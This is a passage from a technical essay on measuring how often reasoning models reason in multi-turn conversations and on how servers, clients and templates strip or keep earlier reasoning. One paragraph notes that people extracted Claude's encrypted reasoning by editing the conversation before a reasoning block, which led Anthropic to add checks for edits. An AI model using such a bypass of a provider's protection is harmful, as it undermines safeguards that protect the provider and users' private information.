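They also checked whether the shorter history explained the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, they repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was 0.068 with the padding and 0.069 without it, so the content of the replies mattered more than their length.

A reasoning rate could behave the same way. A model might reason on 70% of messages with or without a conversation history, but reason much more often on code and much less often on arithmetic when there is a history. An evaluator who compared only the averages would conclude that the history had no effect.

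In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on real chats, using three open reasoning models and GPT-5.2. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better. Deleting all earlier messages, including the user's, made the answers much worse.

All five studies measured answers. None reports how often the models reasoned, and some of the models could not have reasoned.

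| Study | Who wrote the earlier replies | Tested models that can reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | The tested model | All eight |
| Graf and colleagues | GPT-4 | Four of ten, two of them with reasoning off |
| Li and colleagues | The tested model | Four of five |
| Şenol | The tested model | None of five |
| Huang and colleagues | Models in the original chats; the tested model in a follow-up | All four |

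Li and colleagues also capped replies at 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. So the studies give good reason to suspect that conversation history affects a model's behaviour, but they are indirect evidence about how often it reasons.

### Do rankings survive?

Someone choosing between two models may not need to know exactly how often each one reasons. A single-exchange test is enough to compare them if the model that reasons more in the test also reasons more in conversation.

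Safety testing offers some support for this. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 715 single messages and 100 four-turn conversations. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order in both. The single-message ranking was therefore a decent guide to the conversation ranking, but a buyer who relied on it could still have chosen badly. GLM-4-32B came sixth on single messages and first in conversations, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. The two tests used different questions, so some of these changes in rank may have nothing to do with the conversation format.

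Li and colleagues tested models on the same tasks in both settings. Grok 4.5 scored highest when the user gave the whole task in one message, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least when the user spread it over several turns (a loss of 0.137, against 0.164 for Grok).

A single-exchange test can rank models correctly and still overstate how often they reason in multi-turn use. For example, two models that reason on 95% and 80% of a grid's prompts might reason on 40% and 30% of messages in conversation, which preserves their order but cuts both rates by more than half.

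### Are later requests just harder?

Models may score differently on single exchanges and conversations for reasons unrelated to conversation history. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 models on how they reply to people in a suicide or self-harm crisis, using checklists that clinicians had revised for each case. The models averaged 74.2% on 299 single exchanges and 68.5% on 419 conversations, nearly all of them three turns long. Rein and colleagues don't attribute the lower score to the conversation format. The longer cases may be harder, their checklists may require more, or the models' earlier replies may have made their later ones worse, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

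Reasoning rates on different turns are hard to compare when the messages differ in difficulty. A model that reasons less often on the fourth turn than on the first may only be getting easier messages there. Harder messages could also raise the rate and hide an effect of the conversation history.

If people send different messages later in a conversation, a grid of first messages has the wrong messages as well as the wrong history, so its rate is still not the one users get. This objection limits only what an evaluator can conclude about the cause of the difference in rates.

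Reasoning rates have one practical advantage over quality scores, because counting reasoning blocks turn by turn does not require clinicians to rate each turn. Rein and colleagues tried to identify the turn at which replies got worse, but they withdrew the analysis because the clinicians' ratings of individual turns agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

### Own history and scripted history

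A multi-turn test needs model replies in its earlier turns. If the tested model writes them, the test resembles real use, but each model ends up with a different conversation history. The evaluator can instead give every model the same replies, which makes the comparison cleaner but means that each model continues a conversation it would not have had on its own.

*Hy-MultiTurn* fixes the earlier replies in two of its six kinds of task and lets each model write its own in the other four. One of the failures it describes depends on that choice. After a user revised a set of prices several times, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an outdated price. Its own earlier replies still contained the old figure, which conflicted with the correction. Scripted replies that stated the right price each time might have prevented the mistake.

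Whose replies appear in the conversation history can also change a study's conclusion. Huang and colleagues mostly used the replies already in the chat logs, which other models had written, and found that removing them made the answers somewhat worse. When they repeated the test with each model's own replies, removing the replies often made little difference. Graf and colleagues, however, found that replacing GPT-4's replies with a weaker model's changed the scores but usually not the models' ranking.

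Scripted replies usually don't include reasoning, so a test of reasoning rates that uses them can't reproduce the conditions of a service that passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

Researchers must also decide how to produce the user's messages, and each option has a drawback. Wang and colleagues wrote all four user messages in advance, and they acknowledge that a later message can stop making sense if the model gives an unexpected answer. The simulated user in *FIGS* avoids this by responding to the model's answers, but then no two models receive the same messages. Li and colleagues replayed recorded user messages after changing the replies, but a real user who had received "Acknowledged" four times in a row would surely have written something different.

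Either kind of history is closer to the fifth turn of a real chat than an empty one, so these problems don't justify leaving the history out. A history containing the model's own replies is better for estimating how often the model reasons in actual use, while a scripted history is better for comparing how models respond to the same text.

### A paired test

To isolate the effect of history, an evaluator can send the same message with and without it:

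1. Collect conversations that the tested model has had with users, real or simulated, under default serving.
2. Pick later messages that make sense on their own.
3. Send each message several times with its history and several times alone, with the same settings.
4. Count reasoning by the same rule in both conditions, and compare the two counts for each message.

The last step matters because messages differ in how often they call for reasoning. A model might always reason about a proof and never about a greeting, whatever came before. Comparing each message with itself, with and without the history, removes that variation and leaves only the messages on which the history made a difference. Şenol compared results this way in the mathematics test. The model succeeded only without its earlier replies in 34 cases and only with them in 5. The other 105 cases came out the same both ways, so they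 had no bearing on the direction of the effect.

In the invented example, the rate fell from 95% on the first turn to 40% on the fourth. If the evaluator sends the fourth-turn messages without the earlier conversation and the model reasons on 60% of them, then 35 points of the 55-point fall come from the messages, which need less reasoning than the opening ones, and 20 come from the history. If the model reasoned on only 40% of them, the history would have no effect on average, and the evaluator could fix the grid just by choosing better prompts.

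Two additions make the result easier to trust. Running one condition twice shows how much the rate varies by chance. Filling the history with neutral text of the same length, as Li and colleagues did, shows whether any history of that length would have had the same effect.

The paired test's main weakness is its choice of messages. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of later messages in real chats are self-contained. Most of the others depend on earlier messages, as "What is the second?" does in DeepSeek's example. Rewriting such a message to stand alone changes its wording, which may itself affect whether the model reasons. Keeping the user's messages and changing only the replies avoids this problem, but it doesn't test the effect of the user's earlier messages. A paired result is therefore most reliable for self-contained messages, which may not be typical.

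An evaluator who wants only the overall rate, not its causes, can skip the pairing and count how many turns contain reasoning in a representative set of conversations.

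## How the conversation history is put together

To test a message with its history, an evaluator has to know which history the model receives, which rarely matches the conversation on the user's screen. During history assembly, the server splits each reply into reasoning and answer, a client program stores some of it, the provider may remove or restore the reasoning, and the chat template formats what is left. Earlier reasoning can disappear at any of these stages, often without an error message.

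In the train question, the model writes "9:40 plus 3 hours is 12:40, plus 35 minutes is 13:15" in its reasoning block and answers, "It arrives at 13:15." The user then asks about the next train. The model's input for its second reply includes its first answer but may not include the sum from the reasoning block.

### The server splits the reply

A reasoning parser is the program that finds the markers and moves the reasoning into its own field. vLLM, an open-source server for language models, uses a parser for Google's Gemma 4 that also deletes the word "thought", which the model writes as a label at the top of each block.

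The server's operator may have to turn on the parser. People deploying Qwen3.6 on SGLang, another open-source server, are told to enable it during deployment. If the operator forgets, the sum about the train arrives in the main text and the client saves it as part of the answer. Software that later deletes only the reasoning field will leave the sum in.

Sometimes the raw output lacks a marker even when nothing has gone wrong. DeepSeek's encoding notes show that in DeepSeek V4's thinking mode, the chat template puts the opening tag at the end of the prompt, so the model's output contains only the closing tag. An evaluator who searched that output for a pair of tags would report a reasoning rate of 0%.

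### The client stores some of it

The client is the program that holds the conversation, such as a chat app, a coding tool or a developer's own script. Many clients use a message format that predates reasoning models and has no field for reasoning. *Thinking Models*, Moonshot AI's guide to its Kimi models, warns that the message types in OpenAI's programming library don't include the reasoning field, so developers have to check for it and fetch it by name. Fireworks points out that if developers rebuild a message by hand and leave the field out, the model doesn't receive its earlier reasoning.

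According to the developer octo-patch, LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, dropped the reasoning field when it received a model's reply and would have dropped it again when it built the next request. Cursor, a code editor, had a similar problem for customers who used DeepSeek V4 or Kimi with their own accounts. According to a reply in the forum thread *Deepseek-v4-pro error report*, the editor did not send reasoning back during tool use, so the first tool call usually worked and the second step failed.

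Developers noticed these two faults because the provider rejected the requests. If the same client sent the same incomplete history to a provider that accepts it, every conversation would run on that history and developers would have no reason to investigate.

Reasoning can also be lost when a conversation is saved. In March 2026, the developer teknium1 (2026) changed an agent program's database so that reasoning would be kept when a session was reloaded. The program already handled reasoning correctly within a single command-line session. It had to support three formats: plain text from providers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, structured lists from the routing service OpenRouter, and encrypted data from OpenAI.

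A client written to send reasoning back can still miss some of it. Anthropic sometimes encrypts part of Claude's reasoning for safety reasons and returns it as a different type of block. Anthropic warns that a program that keeps only blocks labelled "thinking" silently drops these. Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, had a fault in spring 2026 that lost earlier reasoning.

### The provider removes it or puts it back

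Providers that hide their models' reasoning still need a way to return it to the model. Anthropic attaches an encrypted copy to each reasoning block. The client sends the block back unchanged, and Anthropic's server decrypts the copy to recover the original reasoning. If the block came with an empty text field, the server ignores anything the client writes there. OpenAI also returns encrypted reasoning, or it can store the conversation and retrieve the reasoning from there. With either provider, the model may read text that isn't in the client's transcript.

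The server can also discard reasoning that the client returned correctly. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that each Claude model can read reasoning from only some of the others. If a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the server drops the earlier reasoning without returning an error, and Opus answers without it. A router or a fallback after a refusal can make this switch without the developer asking for it. If the conversation moves back to Fable, Fable can read its earlier reasoning again, because the client still has the blocks.

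On several recent Claude models, the server checks that everything before a reasoning block is the same as when the model wrote it. If someone has edited the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message, the request can fail. Developers can instead have the server drop the affected blocks and list them in the response. If an evaluator replaces a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", as Li and colleagues did, the request could fail this check.

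Whether researchers get an error may depend on the age of their account. According to Anthropic's announcement of the change, the check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on Claude Opus 5.5 and three other models it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Two laboratories running the same script on Claude Opus 5.5 could therefore get different results, with an error for only one of them.

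The most serious problem for measuring a reasoning rate is that the server may turn reasoning off. If a client changes the reasoning setting partway through a series of tool calls, the Claude server accepts the request but silently disables reasoning for it. Anthropic says the server may do the same when the history is incompatible with reasoning, and advises developers to check whether the response contains a reasoning block. But on an adaptive model, a missing block could also mean that the model chose not to reason. An evaluator who counted replies for which the server had disabled reasoning would record a client error as the model's decision. This problem would never show up in a grid of single exchanges without tools.

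### The template writes the final text

The chat template is the last step that removes reasoning from the history. Many templates find the user's last message, keep any reasoning after it, and delete the reasoning before it. Tool results don't count as user messages, so a reasoning block stays in the text through a series of tool calls and is removed when the user sends another message. Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 all use this cutoff when they remove old reasoning, according to Fireworks's guide to training them.

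Template errors can affect every turn except the first. The larger Gemma 4 models, for example, were trained with an empty reasoning block before every reply when reasoning is off. *Fix chat_template*, a patch proposed on Hugging Face for the 26B version, shows that the template added this block before the new reply but not before earlier ones. A single-exchange test has no earlier replies, so the prompt matches the training format. From the second turn on, the earlier replies lack the block and the prompt no longer matches.

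How the conversation history is put together could change how often reasoning models reason. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* says that the larger Gemma 4 models occasionally write a reasoning block even when reasoning is off, and suggests adding an empty reasoning block to the prompt to prevent this.

The server can also remove reasoning before the text is final. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models put their reasoning in messages labelled "analysis". Their prompt format calls for keeping these messages during the current turn and dropping them from earlier turns. vLLM was dropping them twice, which removed reasoning the model still needed. A patch proposed to vLLM (2026) in March describes the server deleting every analysis message before the last completed answer, even when the client had deliberately sent the reasoning back.

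The developers disagreed on the remedy. One patch would have kept the reasoning from earlier turns and dropped it from the current one. The fix for the double removal keeps the current turn's reasoning and drops the reasoning from earlier turns, as the format requires. A result for gpt-oss in conversation therefore depends on the server version as well as the model version.

### One conversation in five forms

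These rules and faults produce a few basic forms of history. To see how they differ, suppose the user in the train example asks, "And the next train?" The model writes "I need the next departure" in its reasoning and looks up the timetable, which returns 10:10. Before the model can continue, the software has to assemble the history again.

The table shows the model's input after each of the user's two questions. Italicized words stand for control markers, which differ between models.

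| Form of history | After the first question | After the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning removed everywhere | It arrives at 13:15. | *tool call* next departure *tool result* 10:10 |
| Kept only in the current tool loop | It arrives at 13:15. | *reasoning starts* I need the next departure. *reasoning ends* *tool call* next departure *tool result* 10:10 |
| Kept throughout | *reasoning starts* 9:40 plus 3 hours is 12:40, plus 35 minutes is 13:15. *reasoning ends* It arrives at 13:15. | *reasoning starts* I need the next departure. *reasoning ends* *tool call* next departure *tool result* 10:10 |
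| Old reasoning replaced by an empty block | *reasoning starts* *reasoning ends* It arrives at 13:15. | *reasoning starts* I need the next departure. *reasoning ends* *tool call* next departure *tool result* 10:10 |
| Old reasoning rewritten in shorter form | Note: added 3:35 to the departure time. It arrives at 13:15. | *reasoning starts* I need the next departure. *reasoning ends* *tool call* next departure *tool result* 10:10 |

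The first two forms both count as stripped history. They differ only while the model is partway through a task that uses tools, so they are identical in a chat without tools. Developers often call the second form "interleaved thinking" and the third "preserved thinking", though "interleaved" can also just mean that the model reasons between tool calls.

A developer can easily produce the empty block by accident. Qwen 3.6 and 3.8 have an option called "preserve_thinking" that keeps earlier reasoning. Fireworks notes that if this option is on but the client has lost the reasoning, the official template puts an empty block before each earlier reply. The model then receives a conversation in which it appears never to have reasoned. An adaptive model that tends to repeat its earlier behaviour, as Mistral-7B did in Şenol's experiment, might keep skipping reasoning as a result.

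Google recommends the last form for agents that work on long tasks with Gemma 4, where the developer summarises the old reasoning and adds the summary to the history as ordinary text. Google doesn't prescribe a format for the summary because the model never learned one, so two developers who follow this advice could give the model quite different histories.

### Defaults by model

The table below shows how earlier turns are handled by default, assuming the client returns whatever the provider asks for. "Removed" means that reasoning stays in the history during the current tool loop and is dropped when the user sends the next message.

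| Model | Reasoning from earlier turns | Can the developer change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | Removed | No |
| Qwen 3.6 | Removed | Yes |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Kept | Yes |
| Gemma 4 | Removed | Yes, with a newer template |
| Kimi K2.5 | Removed | No |
| Kimi K2.6 | Removed | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 Code and K3 | Kept | No |
| DeepSeek V4 without tools | Removed | No |
| DeepSeek V4 with tools | Kept | No |
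| gpt-oss | Removed | Depends on the server |
| GPT-5.2 | Removed | No |
| GPT-5.4 | Removed | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 | Kept | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Removed | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and later models | Kept | Yes |

The Qwen entries come mainly from Fireworks, which checks its own text against the official templates token by token. AI Beat (2026) also reports that Qwen3.6 strips reasoning by default, and Qwen's developers describe the option to keep it as new in that version. For Gemma 4, AI Productivity's *Gemma 4 Chat Template Updated With Preserve Thinking Support* reports that a later template added a similar option. In its formatting guide, Google still tells developers to remove old reasoning.

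Nearly every model family in the table that changed its default went from removing reasoning to keeping it. OpenAI's guide to o3 and o4-mini, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, describes discarding reasoning after each turn. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, the GPT-5.6 models are the first to keep it by default. In the forum thread *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a user found that GPT-5.4 accepted the setting for keeping reasoning and GPT-5.2 returned an error. OpenAI says the GPT-6 models also support keeping reasoning.

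The new default makes it harder to compare versions. If Qwen 3.8 reasoned more or less often than Qwen 3.6 on the fifth turn of a chat, the difference could come from the model or from the default, and a single-exchange grid could not detect the default's effect. To compare the models themselves, an evaluator has to set both to the same form of history.

Whatever the default setting, GPT-5.6 can use earlier reasoning only if the developer continues from a stored response or returns every item of the model's earlier output. If a client saves only the visible answers, the model receives a history without its earlier reasoning, even when the setting is "all_turns". The response shows which setting was in effect, but that doesn't establish that there was any earlier reasoning to include.

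Kimi K3 may be an example of this problem. Moonshot AI says the model always reasons and requires developers to send its earlier reasoning back to it. But in the study by Nepal and colleagues, it reasoned in only 38% of its replies, possibly because the requests left out the earlier reasoning. The model may also generate no reasoning tokens when a reply doesn't seem to need them, despite Moonshot AI's description.

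### A published table of policies

*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, the November 2026 study of deleted reasoning, includes a table of how four providers treat reasoning from earlier turns. Two of its rows conflict with the providers' current documents.

According to the table, Anthropic removes the reasoning from old turns on its server. That is correct for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and models numbered 4.6 and higher keep it. The table may be based on older documentation. A previous version of Anthropic's guide required developers to return reasoning only when using tools.

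The DeepSeek row in the study's table is correct only for conversations without tool calls, but the study is about tool use. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the server ignores returned reasoning in conversations without tool calls, and DeepSeek advises discarding it, as the row states. If the model has called a tool, the client must return the model's reasoning in every later request, including those after the user's next message, or the server sends back an error. LangChain and Cursor users have run into these errors, which confirms that DeepSeek enforces the requirement.

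The table lists OpenAI as recommending that reasoning be carried forward, which fits the newest models better than the older ones. Before GPT-5.6, the default was to use reasoning only within the current turn. According to the table, Gemini uses encrypted "thought signatures" and does not check those from old turns, but Google warns that quality may suffer without them. If so, a client that lost Gemini's earlier reasoning would get worse answers but no error.

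These mistakes don't affect the study's measurements, because the study itself deleted the reasoning from open models run on its own server. But they weaken the claim that stripped history is the normal condition for current models. The claim is stronger for services that forward a conversation from one company's model to another's, since one company can't decrypt another's reasoning.

### Why remove old reasoning

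The plainest reason is cost. Suppose each turn produces r tokens of reasoning. If the software keeps all of it, the second request includes one old block, the third includes two, and so on. Over n turns, this adds

r × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

input tokens. At 1,000 tokens a turn, that is 45,000 extra tokens over ten turns and about 1.2 million over fifty. Providers bill for these tokens, usually at a discount if they have processed the same text recently. The old reasoning also takes up room in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read at once. In the fifty-turn conversation, the last request alone would contain 49,000 tokens of old reasoning.

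Training is another reason. According to Google, Gemma 4 was not explicitly trained on prompts that contain its old reasoning, except during tool calls. Passing it back at other times gives the model an unfamiliar kind of text, so the newer template's option to keep reasoning may not help much. Removing old reasoning would likewise produce unfamiliar text for a model that was trained with it in place. Fireworks advises that customers who train a model should use the same form of history when they serve it.

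Anthropic's restrictions have more to do with security. A competitor can train its own model on another model's reasoning, which is called distillation. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning to make this harder, but it says people found a way around the encryption by editing the conversation before a reasoning block, which could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Anthropic therefore checks for edits. It also limits some models' reasoning blocks to the account that produced them, partly because the blocks can contain private information that someone sharing a transcript can't see.

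### Why keep it

Keeping earlier reasoning in the history can save the model from working something out again. In DeepSeek's example, a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model looks up today's date, works out tomorrow's, and then calls the weather service. When the user next asks about Guangzhou, the model reuses the date and calls the weather service immediately. It may not have needed the earlier reasoning to do this, because the result of the date lookup was also still in the history.

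The benefit may be larger for longer tasks. Google recommends its summaries because an agent that has lost its reasoning can repeat itself without making progress. Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* sets the same rule for its MiMo models as DeepSeek does. If the history contains tool calls, a client that leaves out the reasoning gets an error, which is far more useful to an evaluator than a silent deletion. Xiaomi explains that without the reasoning, the model would have an incomplete context.

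Keeping reasoning can also reduce the computation needed to process requests. With prompt caching, servers save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it if the next prompt starts with exactly the same text. Removing an old reasoning block changes the text at that point, so the server has to process everything after it again. A proposed fix for the template of Gemma 4 E4B gives an example in which the template deleted a tool call's reasoning once the user sent another message, which made about 27% of the saved text unusable.

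Whether removing earlier reasoning saves money depends on the conversation. It shortens every later prompt but loses some of the discount for repeated text. The model may also reason longer to replace what it lost. Anthropic warns that dropping reasoning blocks can significantly increase output tokens, which usually cost more than input tokens.

Anthropic says keeping old reasoning doesn't hurt Claude's performance. This may not hold for other models, since *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* found that some did much worse without their old reasoning while others did slightly better.

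## How history changes the reasoning rate

It helps to know whether a model still writes new reasoning before asking whether it does worse without its old reasoning. When the user asks about the train in the fifth message, the model might reason differently than it would in a new chat. It might skip the reasoning block. It might add up the hours once, when in a new chat it would also check the sum. Or it might write just as much reasoning about something else, such as whether a 13:15 arrival suits the holiday plans.

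The reasoning rate falls when a model skips its reasoning block. Shorter reasoning lowers the rate only if the counting rule sets a minimum length, and reasoning about something else doesn't change it. Researchers have measured length much more often than skipping, so most of the published evidence bears only indirectly on the rate.

### Histories that show only commands

An appendix to *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, October 2026) contains the clearest case of models that stop reasoning because of their history. The agent's task in the study is to move files without breaking locks. It issues one command at a time, up to eight, and sees the result of each. The study calls each command a turn, but it is really a step.

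In one version of the experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi presented the history as plain text with no chat template. They tested two models this way: Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no chat training, and the ordinary Qwen3-8B. The prompt contained the instructions, a short example session, and the real session so far, with labels separating the agent's text from the results. Any text the model wrote before its command counted as reasoning. In some sessions the history kept all of the agent's earlier reasoning, and in others it showed only the commands.

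| Steps with fewer than 20 characters of reasoning | History shows only commands | History keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 82% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 13% |

Twenty characters fit three or four words, so these steps contain essentially no reasoning. If they count as skipped, removing the old reasoning cut the reasoning rate from 84% to 18% for the base model and from 87% to 13% for the ordinary one.

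The prompt asked the models to reason before each command, and every command in the example session followed a sentence of reasoning. The models still stopped reasoning, continuing the pattern of their own recent steps. In an eight-step session, only the first step has no history, and it makes up 12.5% of the steps. The ordinary model's 13% is close to that, so it may have reasoned on the first step and never again. This is only a guess, because the published shares cover all steps together.

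The character counts also showed that the base model had mostly stopped writing new reasoning. Someone looking only at broken locks would have wrongly concluded that the model benefited from old reasoning but not from new reasoning.

### The same model in chat format

When Mouseli and Moayedi ran Qwen3-8B through its chat template with reasoning switched on, it reasoned on every step, and so did the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The contents of the history changed only the length of the reasoning.

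| Average characters of reasoning per step, chat format | Only commands kept | Visible replies kept | Replies and reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | about 8,300 | about 8,300 | about 3,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 1,200 | about 900 | about 800 |

Here, keeping the old reasoning shortened the new reasoning by 57% for Qwen3-8B and by about a third for Qwen3.5-9B. In longer sessions of sixteen steps, Qwen3-8B hit its 4,000-token limit in 1.5% of steps when it could read its old reasoning, compared with 5.4% when it could read only commands.

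Qwen's template removes old reasoning from the history, but the model still reasons in its next reply, probably because of how it was trained. If training used the same template, the model was trained on many conversations in which the earlier replies had no reasoning and the next reply began with some. A history without reasoning is then no sign that the next reply should skip it too. Plain text has no such convention, so a run of commands without reasoning looks like a pattern to continue.

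The template also controls the start of the reply. With reasoning off, Qwen's template inserts an empty reasoning block, and with reasoning on, it leaves the block for the model to write. DeepSeek V4's template inserts the opening marker, so the model can skip reasoning only by closing the block immediately.

The 100% reasoning rate in the chat result offers limited reassurance, because reasoning was switched on and that setting is meant to produce a rate close to 100%. An adaptive model has to choose whether to reason, which makes it more like the plain-text agents. But chat models are rarely served in plain text, so neither version is a good stand-in for an adaptive model in a chat app.

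Some of the drop in length may be due to the format of the old reasoning. To get it past the template, Mouseli and Moayedi had to write it into the history as ordinary text between labels, and the models had probably never been given their reasoning in that form.

### Shorter reasoning for the same problem

A larger body of results comes from Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, first released in April 2026. They gave models the same problems under four conditions:

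- The problem alone in a new chat.
- The problem in one message with a second, independent problem.
- The problem after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data.
- The problem on the second turn of a chat, after an unrelated problem.

The description of the chat condition doesn't state whether the history included the reasoning from the first turn. On MATH-500 math problems, three open models reasoned less in both the chat and Shakespeare conditions.

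| Average reasoning tokens on MATH-500 | Alone | In a chat | After Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3,421 | 2,825 | 2,375 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4,689 | 3,017 | 2,545 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,929 | 1,391 | 1,227 |

The chat condition cut reasoning by 17% to 36%. These averages are comparable only within one experiment. In another run by Rodionov and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B used 8,003 tokens when the same problems were presented alone, and again about half as many when they followed text from Shakespeare.

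The accuracy figures for MATH-500 come from Olmo 3 7B, a small open model whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. In a chat, the final reasoning version's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 92.2% as its reasoning shrank from 3,664 tokens to 2,788. A checkpoint from the first stage of reasoning training fell further, from 94.5% to 89.1%, and its reasoning shrank by 40%. The earlier turns in that checkpoint's test were unusually long, at about 32,000 tokens. The Olmo model without a reasoning mode lost less than one percentage point, and its answers got slightly longer.

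Rodionov and colleagues also tested five models on harder material: 400 olympiad mathematics problems from IMOAnswerBench and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

| Average reasoning tokens | Olympiad, alone | Olympiad, second turn | Science, alone | Science, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 17,404 | 12,364 | 4,722 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 7,530 | 3,638 | 1,353 |
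| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 19,831 | 10,762 | 4,476 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 21,693 | 12,927 | 3,334 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 30,421 | 11,121 | 4,669 |

On the science questions, every model's reasoning fell by more than half. The olympiad results varied much more, with a drop of 40% for Qwen3.5-27B, a drop of 6% for Gemini and a small rise for Kimi. Less reasoning did not reliably mean worse answers. On the science questions, Gemini scored 89.6% alone and 88.7% on the second turn, where it used about a quarter as much reasoning, while Kimi fell from 81.6% to 73.2%.

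None of these figures measures how often a model reasons. An average of 4,722 tokens could come from a model that always reasons briefly, or from one that answers most questions without reasoning and reasons at length on the rest.

### What the models leave out

The MATH-500 results give some idea of which it was. Rodionov and colleagues found the point in each reasoning block where the model first states a possible answer. Subtracting the amount of reasoning before that point from the total gives the amount that comes after it.

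| Average tokens on MATH-500 | Up to the first answer, alone | Up to the first answer, in a chat | After the first answer, alone | After the first answer, in a chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 797 | 753 | 2,624 | 2,072 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 | 533 | 4,115 | 2,484 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 | 649 | 1,273 | 742 |

The models took almost as long to reach a first answer in a chat as in a single exchange, but the reasoning that followed, which is largely checking, was 21% to 42% shorter. If the models had skipped reasoning on many of the problems, the part before the first answer should have shrunk about as much as the rest. It barely changed, so they were probably still reasoning on nearly every problem and checking less.

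The types of sentences in the reasoning also changed. Qwen3-32B stopped reasoning immediately after stating a final answer 57% of the time when given only the problem, and 68% of the time when Shakespeare's text came first. It occasionally mentioned the plays, usually to note that they were irrelevant, and Rodionov and colleagues found no sign that the extra text had confused it.

These comparisons don't show whether the models stopped sooner because of the history or because their reasoning had already gone differently. To check, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model write 64 new ones, varying the text in front of the problem. The reasoning before the cut was the same each time.

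When Gemma 4 31B continued reasoning it had originally written with the problem alone, it finished within those 64 tokens in 35% of cases with the problem still alone, 57% in a chat and 61% after four earlier exchanges. For Qwen3.5-27B, the corresponding rates were 12%, 19% and 29%. This is good evidence that the earlier conversation itself makes a model more likely to stop reasoning.

Asking for more reasoning doesn't prevent the drop. With a prompt that demanded the greatest possible effort, gpt-oss-120b used 27,525 tokens when the olympiad problems were given by themselves and 13,494 when they came after text from Shakespeare. This 51% drop was the same as without the prompt.

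### Rewriting only the old reasoning

The second turn of a chat differs from the first in several ways, including its length, its subject and the presence of an earlier reply. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, Hristov (November 2026) changed only the reasoning from earlier turns, to test whether models reason more briefly when their own earlier reasoning looks brief.

Six open models worked on 12 planning tasks with simulated tools. In one task, the model chooses a rescue plan within limits on cost and risk, and a tool later supplies a new weather report. After three steps, Hristov split each run into two copies. One continued with the original reasoning in its history, and the other with a shorter version by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was told to keep every relevant fact, doubt and planned action. One rewrite cut a passage on vaccine planning from 152 words to 41. The user's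 messages, the tool calls and their results were the same in both histories, and the models were never told to be brief.

In 151 of 172 comparable pairs, the copy with the shortened history used fewer reasoning tokens from then on. The median reduction ranged from 20% to 51% across models. The absolute reduction was small, with a median of 178 tokens, and one run used 2,807 more. Accuracy was about the same, with 165 of 174 answers correct for the original histories and 166 for the shortened ones.

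The median reduction was already 20% on the first step after the split. It was 38% on later steps, but by then the copies had also written different text and sometimes taken different actions.

Hristov tested whether any rewording would have the same effect by paraphrasing the old reasoning at roughly its original length. The median change was +0.7%, with a 95% interval from −8.2% to +9.7%. But correct answers fell from 68 of 69 to 59 of 69, so the paraphrases evidently damaged something, which weakens the control. In a separate test on DeepSeek V4 Flash, terser styles gave larger median reductions, from 24.5% for relaxed prose to 37.4% for the tersest notes, though individual runs often did not follow this order.

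The selection of runs is another weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own rewrites, and the checks excluded 14 of the 72 original runs. The experiment also didn't test removing the old reasoning, so it can't show how that would compare with shortening it. Every step belonged to a single turn, and most software keeps the reasoning during a turn.

Hristov measured length, but a reasoning block can become so short that the reasoning rate depends on the counting rule. A small coding test compared two copies of each run, one with its original history and one with a shortened history. Both had the same finished program and test feedback. When submitting the program, DeepSeek V4 Flash used a median of 489 reasoning tokens with the original history and 12 with the shortened one. An evaluator with a 50-token minimum would record most of the blocks produced with the shortened history as skipped. These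 were successful runs from a selected set, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

Total reasoning can fall by a smaller percentage than reasoning per response. When Hristov shortened reasoning continuously in coding agents, Kimi K2.6 wrote 31% less reasoning per response but produced 25% more responses, so its total reasoning fell by only 14%.

### Four possible explanations

Researchers don't yet know why history has these effects. Four explanations fit at least some of the results, and they make different predictions.

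| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Models skip reasoning after replies that show none, and write tersely after terse reasoning. |
| Mismatch with training | The effect is largest for unfamiliar kinds of history, and training on them removes it. |
| Context length | Reasoning shrinks as the prompt grows, whatever the prompt contains. |
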